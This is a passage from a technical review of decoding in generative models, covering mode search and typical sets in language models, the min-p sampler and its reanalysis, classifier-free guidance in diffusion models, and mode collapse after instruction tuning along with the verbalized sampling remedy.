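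Fixing the length gave fluent translations in the Chinese–English system and also worked for the story model. For one Chinese headline, the empty translation had a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a log-probability of −9.60, so the empty string was only about five times as probable as a fluent and accurate sentence.

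Exact search was too slow at realistic lengths, so Yoshida and colleagues used a modified beam search there. By Bayes' rule, the score of a partial text becomes

log p(partial text) + log p(a | partial text)

The second term is the probability that the finished text will have the property, which they estimated with a small classifier trained on the model's samples.

They compared this with a plain beam search forced to the same length. With a beam of five and the length of the human reference, the new search found the more probable translation in 62.5% of cases and the plain search in 26.4%. The more probable translations scored higher on BLEURT, a learned measure of meaning (63.9 against 59.9), and about the same on BLEU (17.3 against 17.4). So when length is fixed, more probable outputs can also be better.

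Conditioning on length could not fix LLaMA's modes, which had several kinds of flaws, so Yoshida and colleagues conditioned on quality instead. They used a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, to label LLaMA's outputs as good or bad, and trained a classifier on those labels. On 248 instructions, people preferred the conditioned output in 55.0% of comparisons and the ordinary beam search output in 30.5%. The rest were ties.

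The experiments with length are better evidence than those with a quality score. Length doesn't measure quality, so conditioning on it doesn't guarantee that the most probable 12-token translation will be good. Conditioning on a quality score selects for quality directly, so it would probably improve the outputs whatever caused the bad mode. Yoshida and colleagues accept that their classifier did more than remove degenerate text.

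The length experiments don't rule out the information-rate explanation for stories and essays, because twelve tokens are too few for loops or dullness to show. The evidence from translation covers longer text, since Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search at fixed lengths matched beam search on whole sentences. But that result may not apply to stories, which have no source content to reproduce and can always continue with the blandest next sentence.

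### Tasks with few acceptable answers

In 2022, Felix Stahlberg, Ilia Kulikov and Shankar Kumar studied the problem by comparing tasks, using test sets with several human answers to each item and measuring how much those answers overlapped. Translators often produce different sentences from the same source, whereas people who correct the grammar of a sentence mostly agree.

The familiar problems with the mode and with wide beams appeared in translation but not in grammar correction. The models also spread their probability too widely on translation, the more uncertain task.

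Yoshida and colleagues' inequality predicts this difference. A misspelled greeting such as "Hello wrold." has practically only one correction, so a bad output would need about half of the probability to become the mode. The Spanish "Hola" has many translations that share the probability, so a bad output would need less. Copies of the input complicate the comparison, because they are among the most common distractors in translation but are nearly correct, and so almost harmless, in grammar correction.

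Results from general language models suggest the same explanation. The prompts for which LLaMA had a non-empty mode were mostly factual questions with a single answer. In his doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida (2023) plotted the log-probability of the mode against the average log-probability of five samples for each of 1,000 prompts. The two tuned models, Alpaca and Guanaco, had empty modes almost only for prompts whose samples were improbable, that is, prompts for which the model had many answers to choose from.

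Task uncertainty is therefore more the quantity M in the arithmetic's formula than a competing explanation. It also explains why a bigger or better model need not have a better mode. An open-ended request stays open-ended however well a model learns, and a better model may spread its probability over more good answers.

### A typical set for any language model

Meister and colleagues point out that Shannon's theorem about typical sequences does not strictly apply to language models, because each token depends on all earlier ones and a text never continues after its end token. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025; first released in 2024) proves a version that does apply.

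For a text of N tokens, let p_n be the model's distribution for the n-th token given the ones before it. The theorem compares two averages over the same text:

log-perplexity: l = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p_n(y_n)

empirical entropy: h = (1/N) Σ H(p_n)

Here l is the average surprise of the tokens the model drew, and h is the average of the expected surprise at each step. As N grows, the probability that l and h differ by more than any fixed amount goes to zero.

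The proof works because a token's surprise equals the entropy of its distribution on average, whatever came before. The differences between the two therefore behave like fair bets, where past results don't help predict the next one. If no surprise exceeds a fixed limit, the average of many differences shrinks towards zero. For instance, if each token's surprise has a standard deviation of 2 bits, the average over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.06 bits.

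Shannon's typical set compares a sequence with one fixed entropy for the source, but the typical set in this theorem uses h, which depends on the text itself. A degenerate text that is stuck in a loop therefore easily counts as typical. If the model gives the next token of the loop a probability of 0.99 and one other token 0.01, the loop token's surprise is 0.01 bits and the entropy is 0.08 bits, so both are close to zero and to each other.

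For biased coin tosses, by contrast, the entropy stays at 0.72 bits on every toss, and a run of heads falls outside the typical set. Whether a language model's mode is in the typical set therefore depends on whether the model grows more certain as the text goes on, as it does when the text repeats in a loop.

Mudireddy and colleagues say that the theorem implies nothing about quality, since very long samples from their models could be repetitive and ungrammatical and still obey it. They also prove that the typical set is a vanishing fraction of all grammatical texts if the model does not give those texts equal probability. A great many good texts must therefore lie outside the typical set.

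The texts Mudireddy and colleagues tested included an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text written by OpenAI's o1 Pro. Under the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the surprise of each was several standard deviations above its empirical entropy. This seems to contradict Meister and colleagues, who found human text close to the entropy. But the standard deviation in the theorem shrinks as a text gets longer, so a small gap per token can be many standard deviations. Meister and colleagues also used models trained for the task. Mudireddy and colleagues computed the entropy from only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, which underestimates the entropy and widens the gap.

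Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* had less surprise than the entropy, evidently because Llama had memorised them. For *Alice*, the average entropy was 0.11 bits, and the model gave each next word a probability of about 99%. A random sample would still be expected to depart from the book after about 100 tokens. High-quality text can therefore lie above, below or inside the typical range of surprise.

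### Min-p sampling and its reanalysis

Samplers test these ideas in practice. Locally typical sampling adjusts its choice of tokens to the model's uncertainty, and it gained little in human ratings. Min-p sampling uses a simpler signal of uncertainty, the probability of the most likely token. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a way to write varied text at high temperatures.

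The program sets a threshold by multiplying the highest probability in the next-token distribution by a base value, usually 0.05 to 0.1. It discards every token below the threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws one token. Suppose a sentence about rainbows has reached the word "of", and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3 this falls to 34.4%, with "sunlight" at 8.1% and "water" at 3.4%. A base value of 0.1 sets the threshold at 3.44%, which leaves only "light" at 80.9% and "sunlight" at 19.1%. Nucleus sampling keeps all three tokens and others, so "light" gets only 38.2%.

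Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Temperature | GPQA, nucleus | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, nucleus | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
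| 2.0 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Min-p prevented collapse at high temperatures, but nucleus sampling at 0.7 produced the best mathematics score. Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions gives 25%, so min-p's 24.6% at temperature 3 shows that the model still named an option but is not evidence that it still reasoned well.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories from Llama 3 70B and reported that min-p consistently beat nucleus sampling. In creative writing judged by GPT-4 Turbo, min-p at temperature 1.5 won 56.5% of comparisons against ordinary sampling at temperature 1. Mirostat, a sampler that steers text towards a preset average surprise, won 14% to 17%. This counts against the idea that text should carry a particular amount of information, though the comparison comes from the paper that proposed min-p, a rival method.

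Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, checked these claims against the original data. Nguyen and colleagues had left out the ratings for ordinary sampling, a third of all the scores, and added them only after the omission was discovered. They had also pooled every condition into one statistical test, including some that used nucleus sampling with p = 0.1, which leaves almost no variety.

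Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with each of the two other samplers on quality and diversity at three temperatures, using only the settings meant to give high diversity. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons. After correction for multiple tests, only its advantage in quality over ordinary sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. In their reading of the written comments, more people preferred ordinary sampling than preferred min-p.

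Min-p still has a slight lead in the ratings, with a higher average in all 12 comparisons. But the same 53 people gave all the ratings, and each condition had only three stories, so a few stories that happened to turn out well could produce the pattern. In a second study by Nguyen and colleagues, with new settings, min-p's advantages appeared where every sampler scored below its best, so a user who wanted the best stories would gain nothing by switching.

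Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models, each in a base and a tuned version, on GSM8K at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and with six settings per sampler. Trying more settings gives a sampler more chances of a high score, so they compared each sampler's best result after the same number of tries. Min-p scored about the same as the others. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p did better on 2 of 12 models.

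The sweep covered only one benchmark because the computing budget was limited. Mathematics problems reward a single right answer, not variety, so the sweep provides little evidence about creative writing. It also measures something different from Nguyen and colleagues' table, which compares samplers at the same temperature. Min-p is a good choice at a temperature of 2, but there is little reason to use it if the temperature can be lowered.

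## Guidance in diffusion models, 2021 to 2026

A language model gives a score to every possible next token, so lowering its temperature only requires dividing those scores by a constant. A diffusion model produces no such list, and until 2021 it had no setting that traded variety for quality, as truncation does in a GAN. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) suspected that this was one reason GANs still made better images. They introduced guidance to provide such a setting. It pushes each sampling step further towards a label than the learned distribution would.

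### Why less noise gives blurred pictures

Two obvious ways to imitate a low temperature in a diffusion model are to multiply the score (the direction in which density rises fastest) by a number above 1 and to add less fresh noise at each step. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) reports Dhariwal and Nichol's finding that such changes gave blurry, low-quality pictures.

Sampling with less added noise blurs the picture because fresh noise supplies the random variation that later steps turn into details such as individual hairs. At each step, the network estimates the clean picture behind the noisy one. Many clean pictures are possible, and the best estimate is their average, in which such details cancel out. With less noise, the picture stays closer to that average.

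The blur is consistent with a successful imitation of temperature. For Gaussian data and small steps, keeping a fraction τ of the fresh noise's variance multiplies the variance of the finished samples by τ, exactly as raising the density to the power 1/τ would. The match is only approximate for photographs, which are not Gaussian, but blur is still expected because Karczewski and colleagues' high-density pictures were also plain or blurred.

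### Steering with a classifier

Guidance raises the probability of the label given the picture, not the density of the picture. By Bayes' rule, p(x|c) is proportional to p(x) × p(c|x), where x is the picture and c the label, so

∇ log p(x|c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c|x)

An ordinary diffusion model estimates the first term. To estimate the second, Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noisy pictures and computed which change to the picture would make the label more probable. They multiplied this term by a scale s, which amounts to raising p(c|x) to the power s.

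With a scale of s = 1 and a model trained without labels, the classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% chance of belonging to the requested class, but they did not look like it. Raising the scale to s = 10 increased the probability to nearly 100%, and pictures requested as Pembroke Welsh corgis looked much more like corgis.

Guidance also improved a model that already received the label as an input. The table shows this model's results on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

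| Classifier scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10.94 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.59 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 9.11 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Like stronger truncation, stronger guidance raises precision and lowers recall, and FID is best at an intermediate strength. At this size BigGAN-deep had an FID of 6.95, a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28. Dhariwal and Nichol also compared the two methods over a range of settings at 128 by 128 pixels. Guidance gave the better tradeoff between FID and Inception Score throughout, but on precision and recall it was better only up to a certain precision. At similar quality, the diffusion model made kinds of picture missing from the GAN's samples, such as single flamingos and a tench with nobody holding it.

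### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans wanted to remove the classifier, an extra network that has to be trained on noisy pictures. Following its gradient also resembles an adversarial attack, which changes a picture just enough to fool a classifier. FID and the Inception Score rely on a classifier too, so guidance might have improved these scores partly by fooling that classifier.

Their solution uses the diffusion model as its own classifier. The network predicts the noise ε in a picture, and this prediction estimates the score, since ε ≈ −σ ∇ log p, where σ is the strength of the noise. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c) / p(x), so

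∇ log p(c|x) = ∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x) ≈ −(1/σ) [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where ε(x, c) is the prediction with the label and ε(x) the prediction without it. Classifier guidance of strength b changes the prediction to ε(x, c) − bσ ∇ log p(c|x). Substituting the line above gives

guided = (1 + b) ε(x, c) − b ε(x)

If the network predicts 0.5 for a pixel with the label and 0.4 without it, then at b = 3 the guided value is 0.8, well above both predictions. Ho and Salimans trained one network to make both predictions by leaving out the label at random for some of the training examples, and 10% or 20% was enough. Guidance takes two passes through the network at each step. Many programs state the strength as the guidance scale g = 1 + b, so g = 1 means no guidance.

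The next table gives Ho and Salimans's results for ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps.

| b | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 2 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

FID is best with light guidance, and at 64 by 64 pixels it was best at b = 0.1. The Inception Score keeps rising as guidance gets stronger, and at b = 1 it exceeds the score of real photographs.

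### The sharpened distribution

Researchers often say that guided pictures are samples from a sharpened distribution,

p_g(x|c) ∝ p(x|c)^g × p(x)^(1−g)

which is the same as p(x|c) × p(c|x)^b up to a constant. The guidance formula does follow from this distribution if one ignores the noise. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that neither of the two standard samplers, with or without fresh noise, produces it in general.

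To draw from the sharpened distribution, the sampler would need noised versions of that distribution. Guidance instead sharpens distributions that already contain noise, which gives a different result.

One-dimensional Gaussians show the difference. Suppose that the data with a given label have variance 1, that all data together have variance 2, that both have mean 0, and that g = 3. The sharpened distribution has variance 1 / (3/1 − 2/2), or 0.5. Adding noise of variance 1 makes this 1.5. With the noise added first, the two variances are 2 and 3, and guidance aims at 1 / (3/2 − 2/3), or 1.2, which is too narrow. The error builds up over the steps. For the sampler without fresh noise, the final variance works out to

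V_c^g / V_u^(g−1)

where V_c and V_u are the variances with and without the label. Here that is 0.25. The sampler with fresh noise ends at about 0.39. The two samplers disagree with each other as well as with the target of 0.5.

According to Bradley and Nakkiran, guided sampling with fresh noise instead alternates between two moves in the limit of very small steps. It removes a little noise, following the ordinary distribution for the label, then nudges the picture towards a sharpened version of the current noisy distribution.

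In 2024, Muthu Chidambaram and colleagues studied guidance on one-dimensional data with two classes. As guidance grew stronger, samples gathered at the edge of the requested class, and when the guidance scale was large enough, even a small error in the score could push samples outside the class.

### Why the distortion can vanish in high dimensions

Results in one dimension might not apply to images, which have many thousands of dimensions. In *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) studied two Gaussian classes centred at m and −m, where the distance between the centres grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, guidance moved the samples too far from the other class and reduced their spread. In 200 dimensions, the same guidance had practically no such effect, even at b = 15.

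The sampler passes through two phases. At first there is so much noise that the picture could still end up in either class, and guidance pushes it towards the requested one. Later the classes no longer overlap. Near the requested class, the overall density p(x) is then p(x|c) times a constant, so the predictions with and without the label are the same, and guidance, which multiplies their difference, has no effect. The details form in this second phase, so their distribution is correct.

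This result supports the common claim less than it seems to. When classes are so far apart that p(c|x) is almost exactly 1 for every member, guidance reproduces both the sharpened distribution and the ordinary one, but only because the two are practically the same. Real models are far from this limit, since recall fell from 0.63 to 0.32 in Dhariwal and Nichol's experiment. Pavasovic and colleagues attribute the loss of variety in practice to the finite number of dimensions.

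### Classes with several modes

Each class in that proof is a single Gaussian. In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) gave each class several modes, or separate clusters, such as a bird in flight and a bird on a branch. They found that guidance reduces variety in two ways.

While the noise is strong, the sampler responds only to the average of the class, and guidance of strength g pulls the picture towards g times that average. If 70% of a class lies around −1 and 30% around +1, the average is −0.4, so guidance at g = 5 pulls towards −2, beyond the larger cluster and far from the smaller one. When the noise falls and the clusters separate, any picture near the smaller cluster still ends up there, however strong the guidance, but few are near it by then. In the last phase, guidance draws the pictures within each cluster closer together,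 which removes fine variation.

Their experiments with real image models were consistent with this. Strong guidance reduced the variety of overall compositions when applied early in sampling and made fine details nearly identical across images when applied late. Varying the strength during sampling improved both quality and variety.

Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, found the same loss in a toy distribution with eight clusters on an inner ring, which held 80% of the data, and eight on an outer ring. Guided samples missed the outer ring. In the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, vague prompts gave nearly the same person and scene from different random starts. Their remedy adjusts a batch of starting noises together so that the network's first guesses at the pictures differ as much as possible, while a penalty keeps each guess close to its original. In the toy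 example it recovered all 16 clusters. An earlier method that pushed pairs of samples apart recovered the outer ring but reached only four of the eight inner clusters.

### Learning the sharpened distribution directly

In October 2026, Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching*, trained a model to sample from the sharpened distribution itself. They used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction from noise to data. Each training picture x with label c received the weight

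[ p(x|c) / p(x) ]^(ω−1)

where ω is the power that people usually equate with g. With exact densities and correctly scaled weights, training on the weighted pictures is equivalent to training on samples from the sharpened distribution. On a two-dimensional mixture of three Gaussians, the new model's samples followed the target closely while guidance at g = 4 visibly missed it.

ImageNet was harder because another network had to estimate the densities. If that network's estimate of log p(x|c) − log p(x) is off by 1, the weight at ω = 32 is wrong by a factor of e^31, or about 3 × 10^13. A few photographs with overestimated weights would then dominate the training. Falkiewicz and colleagues therefore shrank the differences between weights and capped the largest 1% in each class. The table compares the results with guidance at g = ω. Precision and recall are measured against the ten photographs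 per class that kept a weight above zero.

| ω | Guidance: precision | Guidance: recall | New method: precision | New method: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 128 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

At ω = 4 the new method doubled recall at the same precision. Much of the loss of variety under guidance therefore comes from something other than sharpening itself. The test favours the new method, though, because the same weights were used to train it and to select the reference photographs. These weights are a softened version of the true ones, and the new model still used guidance of 1.5 to generate the pictures.

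Falkiewicz and colleagues also ranked real photographs by their sharpened density. At ω = 1, the ordinary density for the label, simple pictures tended strongly to rank highest, as in Guth and colleagues' results. This tendency nearly disappeared on average as ω grew, though it varied widely between classes. Dividing by p(x) probably cancels it, because a plain background raises a picture's density with or without a label. Among the hammerhead sharks, the lowest-ranked pictures at ω = 32 included what looks like a great white shark with digitally added saber teeth.

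### Guiding a model with a worse version of itself

*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Tero Karras and colleagues, 2024) gave a different explanation for the better quality of guided pictures. As with language models, training penalises a model much more for missing real examples than for producing unrealistic ones, so a model of limited capacity spreads its probability too widely, and some of its samples are outliers that resemble no photograph. Without a label, the model has to cover every class, so it does worse and spreads further. On this account, subtracting the prediction made without a label steers samples away from the outliers.

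If so, the second prediction need not ignore the label. Their method, autoguidance, gives the label to both networks but uses a smaller or less trained version of the model as the second one:

guided = (1 + b) ε_strong(x, c) − b ε_weak(x, c)

The variance formula from the Gaussian example shows how this can work. Suppose the true variance is 1, but the strong model has learned 1.2 and the weak model 1.44. At g = 2, sampling without fresh noise gives a variance of 1.2² / 1.44 = 1. The two models' errors cancel, so the guided distribution is narrower than the strong model's and has the correct variance.

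The errors cancel only if the weak model makes the same kind of error as the strong one, and more of it. Karras and colleagues tested this by damaging a good image model to two different degrees and guiding the less damaged copy with the more damaged one. In one test, the guiding copy had an FID of 9.73 on its own, but the guided result reached 2.56, as good as the undamaged model. With a second kind of damage, the guided result reached 2.55. Because the errors were added on purpose, the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how much of a real model's error the method removes. Pavasovic and colleagues credit autoguidance with improving quality without reducing variety.

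*In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes a version of autoguidance that needs no second network. It runs the same model again with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and uses the result as the weak prediction.

### Oversaturation

Ho and Salimans noticed that strongly guided pictures had saturated colours. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) traced this to the magnitude of the latent vector, the list of numbers that a model such as Stable Diffusion denoises and then decodes into a picture. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the vector's magnitude grew as guidance increased, and vectors with larger magnitudes gave more saturated pictures.

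"Angle Domain Guidance: Latent Diffusion Requires Rotation Rather Than Extrapolation" (2025) proves that guidance pushes samples outward when the requested class lies on the surface of the data, with all other classes on one side of it. The paper's remedy is to turn the predicted clean picture towards the prompt without making its vector much longer. The turn is g − 1 times the angle between the predictions with and without the prompt, up to 60 degrees, where g is the guidance weight.

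The table gives results for 10,000 captions from the COCO photograph collection. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption, and ImageReward is a network that predicts which pictures people prefer. Higher scores are better for both.

| g | Guidance: CLIP | Guidance: ImageReward | Guidance: FID | Angle method: CLIP | Angle method: ImageReward | Angle method: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
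| 2 | 0.316 | 0.711 | 17.5 | 0.315 | 0.727 | 17.4 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.835 | 16.9 | 0.319 | 0.928 | 17.1 |
| 6 | 0.317 | 0.586 | 17.1 | 0.321 | 0.964 | 16.9 |
| 10 | 0.304 | −0.142 | 17.7 | 0.322 | 0.970 | 16.6 |
| 15 | 0.290 | −0.659 | 20.3 | 0.324 | 0.940 | 16.8 |

Past a certain point, stronger guidance made pictures match their captions less well. The drop may look worse here than in ordinary use because the sampler took only ten steps. With 25 steps and the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, guidance had an ImageReward of 0.399 at g = 8 and the angle method had 0.467, a much smaller gap. APG, an earlier remedy from 2024, weakens the part of the guidance that lengthens the prediction without changing its direction. At its best setting, APG nearly matched the angle method on ImageReward (0.966 against 0.970) and had a slightly better FID.

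Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, traced oversaturation to the broad, smooth parts of the picture. Guidance multiplies the push each area gets at every step. If a patch of sky is pushed slightly towards white each time, the pushes add up, whereas pushes that change direction cancel. Removing the slowly changing smooth parts during sampling reduced the oversaturation, while removing fine detail left it in place.

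Their remedy halves the guidance in those areas. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 at g = 15, it lowered saturation from 0.39 to 0.32 and FID from 39.9 to 33.8. At g = 5, ordinary guidance had the better FID (37.5 versus 38.7), so the remedy helps mainly when guidance is too strong. Song and Lai's explanation is compatible with the one based on length, because a steady push in one direction also lengthens the vector.

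### Typical or exaggerated

The guidance formula can also take this form:

guided = ε(x) + g [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

The guidance formula has the same form as StyleGAN's truncation formula, but truncation shrinks the difference from an average. Guidance with g above 1 enlarges the difference, as the caricature program for faces did, and measures it from the model's prediction for pictures in general.

Whether this yields a caricature depends on where the class lies. Suppose three classes lie on a line, centred at −2, 0 and 2, each with variance 1. At b = 3, the sharpened distribution for the middle class still peaks at 0, and its samples concentrate there. For the class at 2, the peak moves to about 2.35, away from the other two classes. Guided samples do not follow the sharpened distribution exactly, but Jin, Xiao and colleagues proved that they also move outward for classes on the surface. In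 Ho and Salimans's example with three Gaussians, guidance moved each class away from the others.

The outward push of guidance has no natural limit. Jin, Xiao and colleagues point out that with two classes centred at 1 and −1, a sample at 1,000 would almost certainly belong to the first class, though it would look unlike anything in that class. Guidance raises p(c|x), which is Rosch and Mervis's cue validity applied to a whole picture. It measures how strongly the picture indicates this category rather than the competing ones.

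Light guidance can bring the pictures as a group closer to real photographs. At b = 0.3, it lowered FID on ImageNet from 7.27 to 2.43. Autoguidance offers a possible reason, since pushing away from a weaker model can remove errors without exaggerating anything. Strong guidance exaggerates what separates the class from the rest, and if the class has several clusters, it concentrates the pictures in the largest one. A strongly guided picture may therefore show the most common kind of scene for its prompt but exaggerate its distinctive features.

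People may prefer some exaggeration. Increasing the scale of ordinary guidance raised ImageReward scores up to a scale of about 4 and then lowered them. Similarly, people chose a slightly exaggerated drawing of a face as the best likeness. But ImageReward predicts which picture people like, and they may like a picture without thinking it the best example of what the prompt describes.

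## Narrowed outputs after instruction tuning, 2022 to 2026

A user can lower guidance when the pictures look too much alike, but cannot reverse the further training that narrows a chat assistant's outputs. A base model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on human preferences. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

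Tuned models follow instructions much better than base models, but many of them give nearly the same answer every time. Researchers call this mode collapse, a term already used for GANs that produced only a few kinds of image.

### A model that favoured 97

In 2022 a researcher at the AI company Conjecture compared OpenAI's base model davinci with its tuned model text-davinci-002. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The tuned model strongly favoured 97, and it still favoured one number when the prompt said the result came from a fair die. Its distribution became much flatter when the prompt looked like a Python program drawing a random number.

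Longer answers narrowed too. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 tended to reply that there is no one answer to the question, and it gave many of the tokens a probability above 99%. When the researcher rewrote a sentence in the middle of the reply, the model usually returned to almost the same ending. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it became usefully varied, so the narrowing was more than the effect of a lower temperature. The example was somewhat overstated, because a reader who reran the question found that only about 36% of the replies began with the evasive answer.

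The researcher first blamed RLHF. OpenAI's documentation later showed that text-davinci-002 had received only supervised fine-tuning, on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7.

In early 2023, others at Conjecture repeated the test with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and with code-davinci-002, the base model of both tuned models. The RLHF model did not favour 97. On a few prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models', and on one prompt it was the lowest. The testers suggested that RLHF might narrow a model less than ordinary fine-tuning because it usually penalises moving away from the base model, while ordinary fine-tuning does not.

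This test measured how widely probability was spread over the possible values of a single number, but outputs can narrow in other ways. OpenAI researchers once trained a model too hard to write cheerful text, and its stories ended in wedding parties whatever the prompt. The wording of such stories could vary a good deal while the plot stayed the same. In 2023 Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, and over 90% of them were repeats of the same 25.

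### The typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attributed mode collapse to human annotators' preferences. Psychologists have found that people like familiar things and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected annotators to favour conventional answers over equally good but less conventional ones, a tendency they call typicality bias. "Typical" here means probable under a base model, so it refers to text near the mode, not to Shannon's typical set.

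They write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε

where r_true is how useful the answer really is, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the base model, ε is noise, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is above zero, the more probable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

RLHF looks for the distribution π with the highest value of

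average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the penalty for moving away from the base model, and β sets its weight. The best distribution multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r/β). The bias adds α log π_ref to the reward, which contributes a factor of π_ref^(α/β), so the result is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, the second factor is constant, so their probabilities are proportional to the base distribution raised to a power γ above 1. This is the same as sampling whole answers from the base distribution at a temperature of 1/γ.

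Suppose annotators find ten jokes about coffee equally funny, and the base model gives one of them a probability of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6, and tuning raises the first joke's probability to 0.91.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias with HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers, matched by prompt and correctness rating, and compared the answers' probabilities under two base models. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other (both ±0.07), so raters found the more probable answers more helpful.

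However, the more probable of two equally correct answers may also have been clearer or better organised, and the bias in the formula would then include real differences in quality. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so setting γ to 0.57 would not show how much a real model's outputs will narrow.

The formula also predicts that a tuned model settles on whichever good answer the base model already favoured. In the 2022 comparison, text-davinci-002's ranking of numbers looked unrelated to its base model's, so sharpening alone cannot explain its preference for 97. Specific training examples can also affect a model's outputs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's stock story about a lighthouse and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories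 in its tuning data.

### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. They argue that a narrowed model still returns the most probable response to each prompt, but that the most probable response to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied set. The probabilities in the response may differ from those the model would compute for those exact strings.

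They compared this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list of five, collecting 30 answers per topic with each method. To measure diversity, they used a network to turn each answer into a list of numbers and calculated how far apart the lists were, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a separate study, 30 people rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

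| Task | Measured: one at a time | Measured: list | Measured: with probabilities | Rated: one at a time | Rated: list | Rated: with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for probabilities gave the most variety in every row, but asking for a plain list gave 59% to 89% of the measured gain. Human raters saw almost no difference between the two for jokes. For stories, nearly all of the gain they noticed came with the probabilities.

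The method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Asking for answers with probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.01, raised diversity further. Another language model rated the quality of poems about the same, but smaller models wrote somewhat worse text when they had to produce several answers at once.

The variety can also improve training data. *Verbalized Sampling* describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 mathematics problems to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The smaller model then solved 32.7% of the test problems if GPT-4.1 had written the training problems in lists with a probability for each, 30.5% if it had written plain lists, and 26.1% if it had written them one at a time. Without the extra training, it solved 27.2%.

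*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from verbalized sampling on questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers reached a coverage of 92.8%, while verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities, reached 87.2%. With a small Llama model, the two did about equally well. This task asks for as many correct answers as possible, so it does not test whether stating probabilities helps a model write less conventional stories.

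### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

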